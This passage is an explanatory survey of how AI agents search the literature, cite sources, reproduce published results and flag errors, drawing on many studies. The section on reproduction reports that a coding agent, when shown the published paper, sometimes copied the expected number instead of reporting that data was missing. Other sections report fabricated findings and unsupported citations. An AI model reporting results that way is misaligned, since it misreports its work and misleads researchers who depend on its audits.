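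They then applied the method to the remaining records and checked 500 of the 36,816 that it rejected. Two of the 500 were relevant. That error rate of 0.4 percent would mean about 147 missed papers across all the rejected records, compared with 1,819 found. The estimate is very rough because it depends on two cases, but it shows why a reviewer should ask how many relevant papers a tool missed, rather than how many of its decisions were right.

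### Reading, revising the plan and running code

The agent takes notes on each paper it keeps. For the grants question, it would record how long the grants were, who received them, how the researchers measured novelty and what they found.

An agent's accuracy depends on what it has to extract. In the test by Zabaleta and Lin, the models got the publication year right 97 percent of the time, but the strongest recovered only 30 percent of the evaluation results and 25 percent of the limitations that human annotators had recorded. Otto-SR did far better on the medical data in its own test, with 93.1 percent accuracy against 79.7 percent for humans. A trial's sample size is easier to extract than a limitation because it is a single number in a predictable place, while a limitation may take a paragraph to explain.

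The answer may depend on a study's limitations. Nielsen and Qiu, for example, cite a 2011 comparison of two American funding schemes. The more successful scheme gave longer terms, but it also funded people rather than projects and tolerated early failure. An agent that notes "longer grants produced more novel work" has found a real and relevant paper but drawn a conclusion the paper can't support.

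Human notes contain errors too. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* describes a test of ISLaR, an AI review platform, on studies of pneumococcal vaccination. The human reviewers had also disagreed with one another in 61 percent of the cases where the platform made an extraction error. Some of the machine errors in a benchmark are therefore in cases that people also find hard.

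It is unclear whether the notes save time. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which five experienced reviewers in Japan extracted information from papers on mpox. They averaged 27.5 minutes per paper with a summary from OpenAI's o3 and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 minutes slower with the summary to 17.3 minutes faster. The reviewers made no errors with or without it. The trial covered only 20 tasks, and o3 received just the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one.

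Screening seems to save much more time. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, used OpenAI models to redo two reviews on liver disease. Screening took the models 3 hours for the first review and 2 hours for the second, compared with an estimated 62 and 30 hours for a person. The models kept 93 and 86 percent of the eligible studies. A model can reject hundreds of abstracts without anyone looking at them, whereas the reviewers in the Japanese trial still had to assess each paper.

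The agent should also use its notes to revise its plan. If it notices that the two American schemes differed in several ways, it should look for a funder that changed only the length of its grants. A fixed list of queries can't adapt in this way. In practice, though, repeated searches return much of the same material. In one part of the MetaSyn study, GPT-Researcher's searches returned 260 results per question but only about 48 different articles.

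If the agent finds several good studies, it can write code to combine them. Imagine three that report how much longer grants raised the share of novel papers: by 6, 2 and −1 percentage points, with standard errors of 3, 2 and 2. The usual method gives each study a weight of one divided by its squared standard error:

(6/9 + 2/4 − 1/4) ÷ (1/9 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1.5 percentage points

The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the combined evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the agent misplaced a decimal point and read the first standard error as 0.3. The same code would run without an error message and give 5.8 points with a margin of only 0.6, which would make weak evidence look like a precise finding.

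Mistakes like this reach the final text. When Zou and colleagues had a model draft their two reviews, the results sections misreported sample sizes and effect estimates, left out important outcomes and sometimes included findings that didn't exist.

### Writing the report with citations

Finally, the agent turns its notes into a report and cites a source for each claim. A reader can check whether each link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated these checks for 14 models on research questions from two benchmarks.

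For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. But the pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were both just under 50 percent. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent. These results fit Lotz and Wenzel's estimate that a quarter to a half of citations fail in this way, though the weakest models failed more often.

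The researchers varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, and found that the sources supported a smaller share of the cited claims when the models searched more.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different sources as the number of sources grows. A language model judged the claims and marked them as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which may have penalised models for claims they weren't sourcing there. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but strict judging alone wouldn't explain the decline, since the same rules applied at every depth.

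Reasoning models with search sometimes cite dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems, mostly from 2025. Between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses these systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for two deep research agents and 4.8 percent for models that did a simpler search.

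Dead links are fairly easy to fix, because simple software can test a link. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, dead links fell below 1 percent of citations. For GPT-5.1, they fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent.

Invented references have also started to appear in published research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a search for them in the computing education literature. At the field's SIGCSE conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. They are still rare, but an agent that searches the literature could now copy an invented reference from a published paper.

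Small error rates add up over a long report. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 claims in a report are right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. The average report would contain one error. To have a 95 percent chance of a clean report, each claim would need to be right about 99.9 percent of the time. At 77 percent, the best score in the citation test, a clean report of 50 claims would turn up about twice in a million.

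Real errors aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands one important study, it may get five claims wrong, so errors are concentrated in fewer reports, each with more of them. A checker that caught and corrected nine errors in ten would raise accuracy per claim from 98 to 99.8 percent, and the chance of an error-free report from 36 to about 90 percent. But this only works if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent, and another copy of the same model might.

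### How training teaches a model to search

A capable language model can use a search tool with only written instructions, and reinforcement learning makes it better at this through practice. In a common version, developers give the model a question whose answer they know and let it try, say, eight times. Each attempt includes reasoning, searches and a final answer, which a program marks as right (1) or wrong (0). If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

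Training rewards the final answer, so nobody has to label which queries were good. If successful attempts tended to include a second search after a poor first one, the model will learn to search again. It may also learn bad habits, because an attempt that reached the right answer by luck gets the same reward as one that reached it through good reasoning.

This method needs a reference answer to check against, and the grants question doesn't have one. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), an agent succeeds at a task with one short answer if its answer matches the reference. The benchmark scores research reports by degree, on coverage, depth of insight, adherence to the instructions and accuracy of citations.

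Developers can train a model to write reports by having a second model grade them against a rubric, or list of criteria, and using the grades as the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, includes instructions for judging citations. A factual sentence with no citation scores zero for coverage, and a cited passage counts as relevant if it supports some of the sentence's key points. A report could score well on both coverage and relevance by citing a relevant page for every number, yet still get some of the numbers wrong. Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern, and such rewards are one possible cause.

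Training can also teach a model a habit that causes errors in other settings. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer open models working on mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited much more, and in every pair the newer model invented more references per response. The paper suggests that the models had learned to cite while using search and kept citing when they couldn't search.

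### Dividing the work among several agents

A scaffold can run several agents at once. Typically an orchestrator makes the plan, "researcher" agents each take a part of the question, and "searcher" agents summarise pages for them. On the grants question, one researcher agent could look at medical funders while another looked at ways to measure novelty. This saves time, and each agent only has to track a small share of the sources.

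The drawback is that information passes through several rounds of summary. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They traced errors through three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. The cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the claims in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent of those from MS-Agent and 7.1 percent of those from TrajectoryKit.

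Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9 percent of the sampled sentences in these summaries had errors. In AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0 percent. Combining sources seems much harder than summarising them one at a time, which would also help explain why more searching made citations worse.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, even though it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher agents did. It writes the final text, so all its mistakes reach the reader, while many of the other agents' mistakes never make it into the report. About 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a source. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, often cited a source for an invented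 statistic that the source didn't contain.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors were around four points, so some of the gain may be noise. The team's automated judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of a sample of sentences.

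### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Agents can also compete. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes new hypotheses instead of summarising old results. A scientist gives it a goal, such as explaining how grant length affects novelty, and a supervisor program assigns the work to specialised agents that all run on Gemini 2.0.

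The generation agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, searching for earlier work and breaking each hypothesis into assumptions that it can check one at a time. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using longer debates for the leading ones. The evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions compete with the originals instead of replacing them, so a bad revision doesn't overwrite a good hypothesis.

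Another agent groups similar hypotheses so that the system can compare them and remove duplicates. One more collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for the next round, without changing the model itself. Scientists can add their own hypotheses or reviews at any point.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for A's expected score is

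E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K limits how much one match can change the rating.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points, to 1224, and lowers the other's to 1376. If it had lost, as expected, its rating would have dropped by only 8 points, to 1192.

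Co-Scientist rates hypotheses much as chess players are rated, except that a language model picks the winner of each match by comparing two hypotheses. The rating predicts how often the model will prefer a hypothesis again, and its formula includes no experimental results. Even if every hypothesis is false, one will rank first. If the model favors detailed mechanisms, false hypotheses with detailed mechanisms will rank higher. More debate won't necessarily help, because the debating agents may all make the same mistakes.

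The ratings are somewhat informative. Gottweis and colleagues tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that answers with higher ratings were right more often. The top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. But experts had already answered these questions, and the ratings' reliability could be quite different in a tournament among untested hypotheses.

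Ratings also rose as the system ran for longer on 203 research goals. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the experts' best guesses. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the system assigns these ratings itself and that they may reward qualities that have little to do with accuracy. The rise shows that the system got better at producing hypotheses that it rates highly. Scientists had to choose some and test them in the laboratory to find out whether any were true.

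### What a search cannot reach

However well an agent reads, it can only use the text it can access. In the MetaSyn collection, 57.0 percent of the articles had free full text in PubMed's archive. Publishers' websites also often block automated visitors. In one test by Rao and colleagues, 7 to 17 percent of the cited addresses blocked access, mostly at academic publishers. An agent that can't open a paper may have to rely on the abstract, which might not mention, for example, that scientists with longer grants also received more money. Paying for access solves part of this problem, and Co-Scientist can search a private collection of papers that a scientist provides.

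Even with a subscription to every journal, an agent can't find results that nobody published. Suppose 20 funders try longer grants, 15 see no benefit and don't publish, and 5 see an improvement and publish. An agent that finds and correctly reads every paper on the subject will report five successes out of five. More searches would only make it more confident. Reviewers can look for statistical signs of missing studies, but to get the missing results, someone would have to ask the funders.

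Other knowledge has never been written down. A programme officer may know that scientists on seven-year grants had to justify themselves every spring and so behaved as if they had one-year grants. A technician may be able to tell by looking at a cell culture that an experiment is about to fail. People pick up this tacit knowledge by doing the work or talking to those who do, and an agent can't find it by searching unless someone writes it down.

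## Can agents reproduce published results and find errors in them?

Reproducing a published result avoids some of these limits, because everything an agent needs should already be on a computer. Scientists rarely do it, mostly because it takes a lot of work. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents can judge reproducibility, cites one project in which 347 social scientists reproduced 110 papers.

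### Rerunning the code and rewriting it

Suppose the psychologist from the walking experiment has posted her data and code. An agent downloads both and reads her instructions, if she wrote any. It then has to rebuild her computing environment by installing the right versions of the programming language and add-on packages. Her script may look for the data in a folder that exists only on her laptop, or use a package that has changed since. The agent corrects the folder name, installs the older package, runs the script, reads the error message and tries again. When the script finishes, the agent compares its output with the published gap of 6 points.

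In a harder version of the task, the agent gets the researcher's data and a description of her methods but not her code, so it has to write the analysis itself. For example, if the description mentions that she excluded late pupils, the agent has to decide how late a pupil must be to be excluded.

Rewriting the code can reveal problems that rerunning it can't. If her code drops the wrong 15 pupils, a rerun drops them too and returns 6 points. But a failed rewrite is harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the agent's work, the description or the data.

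### The trial with ChatGPT

The best comparison of people and AI at this work is a randomised trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. People in the "AI-led" teams weren't allowed to read the article or look at the code and data, and had to upload everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came before reasoning models were widely available.

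Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results from one of 12 studies in leading social science journals, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the results and knew of errors in the code. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
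|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. That difference is statistically significant, though the human-only teams using Stata, a statistics program, did especially well and may account for much of it. In focus groups afterwards, members of the assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times did not differ significantly between the two groups.

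People weren't good at finding errors either. The average team missed 85 percent of the known ones, and the AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than the human-only teams. Teams reported an average of about 0.7 false alarms and 1.9 real errors, and the number of false alarms didn't differ significantly between the three groups. So the AI-led teams' main problem was missing real errors rather than reporting false ones.

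The 37 percent figure comes from people relaying messages to and from a chatbot. ChatGPT could run Python, but the studies' code was in Stata or R, so someone often had to run code elsewhere and report the results back. Brodeur and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound on what an automated system could do. They also trusted the AI-led teams not to look at the files, and offered no reward for doing well.

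### Agents that run the code themselves

By 2026, coding agents could carry out an entire reproduction on their own. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task asks for one coefficient or a value read from a plot. The researchers removed the papers' titles and author names from the files, blocked web search and ran each agent three times.

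Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, including all of them for 78.0 percent of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent of the tasks right, including all of them for 35.8 percent of the papers. Much of the gap came from rebuilding the software environment. Codex gave up on 17.8 percent of the tasks, often because of a missing package or a folder path that worked only on the original computer, while Claude Code always produced an answer.

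Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report this. Both agents always did so when they didn't have the published paper. When the researchers also provided the paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63 percent because it sometimes copied the expected number from it. Codex's score fell to 90 percent.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents, which still had the paper, to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the published ones. Codex dropped to 60 percent on the impossible tasks. Claude Code scored 70 percent, no worse than with the paper alone, so in its case the harm seems to have come from seeing the published results. Each percentage rests on only 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each). Still, it is safer to hide the published numbers from an agent used as an auditor,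 and to avoid asking it to "confirm" them.

### Working from the methods text

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tested whether agents could do the harder task of reproducing results without the original code. They used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced with the original code. One language model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

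Between 78 and 91 percent of the coefficients that the agents produced had the right sign, depending on the model and scaffold, but guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68 percent. The best system, GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, also put more than 80 percent of its coefficients within the original 95 percent confidence intervals. However, it left about a fifth of the coefficients blank. If those count as failures, it got the sign right for roughly 74 percent. For more than a fifth of the tables, its numbers were on average within 2 percent of the originals.

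The largest group of discrepancies arose because the papers' descriptions were incomplete or didn't match the original code. For example, one dataset coded Democrats as 200, but the paper didn't mention this. Claude Code assumed the value was 100, while GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. A correct guess lets an agent fill in the table without revealing the gap in the description, so stronger agents may be worse at detecting unclear writing.

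Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers. About half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs, although the overall grade for a table usually stayed about the same. A single failed rewrite is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Running the agent several times would help and would be affordable, since the best system costs about $7.50 and takes about 35 minutes per paper. By comparison, Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 for reproducing a study from a top economics journal, although that is for the easier job of rerunning existing code.

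### Better models or easier tasks?

The two studies differ in their models, tools and tasks, so the rise from 37 percent in 2024 to 78 percent in 2026 is not an exact measure of AI progress over those two years.

The clearest evidence that models have improved comes from CORE-Bench, an older set of reproduction tasks from computer science, social science and medicine. On its hardest level, an agent running on GPT-4o scored 19 percent in 2024. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the same scaffold later scored 51 percent with Claude Opus 4.1. They also ran Claude Code on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, with names and titles removed, and it got 89 percent of the tasks right. It scored 100 percent with names and titles left in, which suggests that it sometimes recognised the papers. The tools have improved too, and an agent that can run R and read its own error messages doesn't need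 a person to pass code back and forth.

Easier tasks probably explain less of the rise than they seem to. SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only papers whose code works, apart from the ten impossible tasks, but the organisers of the ChatGPT trial had also reproduced every result beforehand with only small adjustments. The papers differed in other ways, such as the statistics software they used, so measuring exactly how much of the rise is due to easier tasks would require running current agents on the 12 original studies.

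Task difficulty matters much more for how well an agent would do on a paper picked at random. *PRBench* (2026) asks agents to reproduce the computational results of a published physics paper without being given its code. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 percent overall, although the same model got 62 percent of the social science tasks right. *REPRO-Bench* is hard in another way. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), it deliberately mixes papers that reproduce well with papers that don't, and an agent has to rate each from 1 to 4. The best agent in 2025 was right 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. That score is now old, but an auditor faces the same kind of mixture, because nobody knows in advance which papers will reproduce.

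### Finding errors by reading

Many papers come without usable data or code, but an agent can still look for mistakes in the text. Interest in this grew after a scare in late 2024 about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), a mathematical error had made the level of one chemical appear to exceed the safe limit, when it was really a tenth of the limit. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the error in seconds.

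After that test on a known error, volunteers started The Black Spatula Project, an open-source effort to find unknown ones, and practised on papers that their authors had withdrawn. By early 2025 they had analysed around 500 papers. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives the false alarm rate as around ten percent. It also reports that the project's founder, Steve Newman, saw the biggest bottleneck as finding experts to check the flagged errors.

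"Ten percent" could mean that a tenth of the flags were wrong, or that the tool wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound papers. These two rates can be very different, as the example at the end of this section shows.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms more carefully. Its checker used GPT-5 to find objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then again to filter out false alarms. In 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of papers and an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

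The researchers then checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. When they planted 90 mistakes in 15 altered copies of their own papers, the checker found 60 percent of them. In one real error it found, a paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million sentence pairs as having 30 million.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human checkers judged 86 of them substantive, meaning they could change some results or mislead a reader. Finding one of these took almost four flags on average. It would probably take more in a random sample of papers, because all 60 papers here had at least one flag that the AI checker had marked as potentially substantive. The large share of minor mistakes fits the prediction by Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, that a full audit of the literature would find some fraud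 and many more ordinary errors.

How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, and kept clean copies to count false alarms. When they used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. Much longer instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3 percent. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which uses several models, caught 70.6 percent.

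Skepthical was especially good at catching misrepresented citations, because it had to open each cited paper. In astrophysics it caught 46.7 percent of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too, but it never did. In machine learning, requiring Skepthical to open the cited papers gave it no advantage, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better.

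On the clean copies, fewer than 10 percent of most systems' flags were clearly false. For mathematics, however, 30 percent of the leading systems' flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine learning papers. Other AI models judged nearly all of these flags, and the rates leave out ambiguous ones, so the true figures could be higher. Some studies don't count false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, planted 100 errors in ten papers and measured only how many the systems caught.

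Planted errors are also an imperfect guide, because real mistakes may be stranger or more subtle than the ones researchers think of planting.

### Finding errors by calculating

Agents may find more errors if they redo the work. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 111 published papers in computational physics and the free simulation software the original researchers had used. Huang told the agent to reproduce each paper, without mentioning criticism. The agent chose which numbers to attempt, and it came within 5 percent of the published value for 76 percent of them.

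The agent also raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, or 42 percent. It raised 85 of its 88 concerns only after running a calculation. In a paper on a very thin semiconductor, for instance, it calculated an energy splitting of 429 units, while the paper reported 571. Laboratory measurements give 400 to 410, and the agent's method had worked on a similar material in the same paper.

This result doesn't show that reading is useless, because reviewers had read these papers before publication and had presumably already caught many of the errors that reading can catch. It also doesn't show that 42 percent of the papers are wrong, because Huang alone classified the concerns and doesn't report how many were false alarms. The agent makes mistakes too. A reviewer found an error of interpretation in its six-page critique of a paper on transistors just by reading the critique.

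*PaperAnchor* (2026) more directly compares checking numbers by reading with checking them by recalculation, using research drafts written by AI agents. A person recomputed 122 of the numbers from the raw files and found 13 errors. Software that recalculated the numbers had caught 11 of these errors, and an AI auditor had caught 2. But the software also flagged 24 numbers that earlier audits had judged correct.

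Human audits are an imperfect standard for judging agents. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86 percent of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the humans.

Sometimes AI only needs to write the program that checks for errors. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) describes how the chemist Christmann used an AI-powered tool to go through 3,000 files of supporting data and found systematic errors in the reported masses of molecules. In some cases a measurement appeared to confirm a value that the researchers had miscalculated, though a good measurement shouldn't match a wrong prediction. Ordinary software can do this arithmetic the same way every time, so it is easier to trust than a model's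 opinion of a paper.

### Auditing reference databases

Scientists often take numbers from databases instead of the original papers, so one wrong entry can spread to many studies. An entry is easier to check than a paper because the auditor only has to compare it with its source.

*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives some examples of errors in such a database. Superconductors lose their electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For iron selenide this is about 8 degrees above absolute zero, but the database recorded 109, the value for a layer of iron selenide one molecule thick on another material. It also gave one compound's temperature to a different compound from the same paragraph. The researchers had two models that hadn't helped build the database read the source papers in full and check a sample of the entries.

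*ORCHID* (2026) used an AI-assisted audit to compare a database of heat and energy measurements with the printed pages. It found that 3 of 110 values from the literature were wrong (2.7 percent, confidence interval 0.9 to 7.7 percent), and the team then made corrections. *LitMOF* (2025) has agents repair crystal structures by comparing them with the original papers.

An entry can pass these integrity checks even if the science behind it is wrong. In the superconductor database, the temperatures for some hydrogen compounds come from theoretical calculations. An auditor comparing these values with the papers would find them correct, even if no laboratory had ever observed them.

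### How much human checking do the flags need?

Suppose a checker goes through 10,000 papers, of which 5 percent have a serious error. It catches 80 percent of the bad papers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. Then:

- Of the 500 bad papers, it flags 400 and misses 100.
- Of the 9,500 sound papers, it flags 475.
- It raises 875 flags, of which 400, or 46 percent, are right.

So a checker with a false alarm rate of 5 percent can be wrong more than half the time it raises a flag. There are 19 sound papers for every bad one, so even a small error rate on the sound papers produces many false alarms. In general, if a fraction p of papers are bad, and the checker flags a fraction s of the bad papers and f of the sound ones, the share of its flags that are right is

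ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is why the two readings of "ten percent" for the Black Spatula Project matter. The figures from Bianchi's and Zubeldia's teams are shares of flags, so they depend on how common errors were in the papers those teams tested. In a field with fewer errors, a much larger share of the same tool's flags could be wrong.

Suppose an expert needs two hours to review a flag. The table shows how the work changes if serious errors are rarer or the checker is more careful, while the catch rate stays at 80 percent.

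| Bad papers | Sound papers wrongly flagged | Flags | Flags that are right | Expert hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 875 | 46% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 1% | 495 | 81% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 575 | 14% | 14.4 |

All of these are much better than having no checker. If auditing a paper takes eight hours and 5 percent of papers have errors, an expert choosing papers at random would need 160 hours on average to find each bad one. A tool whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work if someone checks the flags before anyone acts on them. Publishing all 875 flags unchecked would wrongly report errors in 475 sound papers.

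In the first row, the experts still need 1,750 hours, or roughly a year of one person's full-time work, and they have to know the right fields. The checker also missed 100 bad papers, so about 1 in 91 of the 9,125 papers it passed has a serious error.

When a problem is rare, even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct flags. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an analysis that found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed in 2026, or about 36 in 10,000. A checker that caught all 36 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other papers would raise about 100 false alarms. When the company GPTZero scanned papers from NeurIPS, a big AI conference, for invented citations, an employee verified every flag by hand, according to Fortune (2026).

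Verifying a citation takes a few minutes, which makes this practical. Verifying a claim that a proof is wrong can take an expert days, and Zubeldia's team found the most false alarms in mathematics. The time it takes to check each flag therefore matters as much as the number of flags. An agent can reduce that time by supplying a short script for the expert to run that reproduces the discrepancy.

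## Can machines predict which findings will replicate, and should such scores guide attention?

Replicating a finding is much slower and more expensive than checking a paper's numbers, so a cheap forecast of whether it would replicate could be very useful. The SCORE programme began in 2019 to test whether people or machines could make such forecasts.

### The replications behind the forecasts

SCORE's researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. They also had to replicate some of the claims to score the forecasts. They picked 1,500 of the papers as candidates, but started work on only 198 and finished 164, about 4 percent of the original sample. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that they were limited by resources and by the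 supply of researchers with the right interests, expertise and equipment.

The team tested 274 claims from those 164 papers. For 151 of the claims, or 55.1 percent, the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The rate was 49.3 percent when counted by paper.

The two rates differ because some papers contributed several claims. Suppose one paper has four claims that all replicate, and two other papers have one claim each that fails. Four of the six claims replicated (67 percent), but only one of the three papers did (33 percent). Counting by paper weights every paper equally, so a paper with three successes in four claims adds 0.75 to the total. SCORE's rate by claim was higher because papers with more tested claims did better on average. The rate by paper is safer to use if claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, because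 four successes in one paper are then more like one piece of evidence than four.

Small samples in the replications explain few of the failures. A typical replication had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The effects were usually smaller the second time, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Tyner and colleagues expected some of this drop because they selected only positive results, and results that were positive partly by luck tend to shrink when repeated.

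### People against machines

Two teams collected human forecasts. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets that paid out according to the replication results, so an asset's price served as a forecast. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim, and the researchers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026), Mody and colleagues checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73 percent of them correctly and repliCATS 68 percent, while the best versions of the two methods reached 76 and 78 percent. With so few replications, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gap between the methods is too small to show which is more accurate. Both had an AUC of 0.76, which means that a randomly chosen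 claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The three machine teams did worse. One, at Pennsylvania State University, filled a prediction market with trading bots. The other two teams' systems, MACROSCORE and A+, used methods such as scoring measurable features of a paper and analysing the structure of its argument. The teams had few replication outcomes to learn from, so they built their systems to predict the human experts' judgements. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the scores modestly matched the overall distribution of expert opinion but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

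Earlier work was more encouraging, but some of it had problems. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. A later critique, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the scores correlated with language style, which does not affect whether a finding replicates.

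Combining people with bots might help, and Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested markets that do this in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. But the bots had trouble telling claims apart. According to a review on PREreview, the artificial market's prices all ended between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate.

### Three rounds of a public challenge

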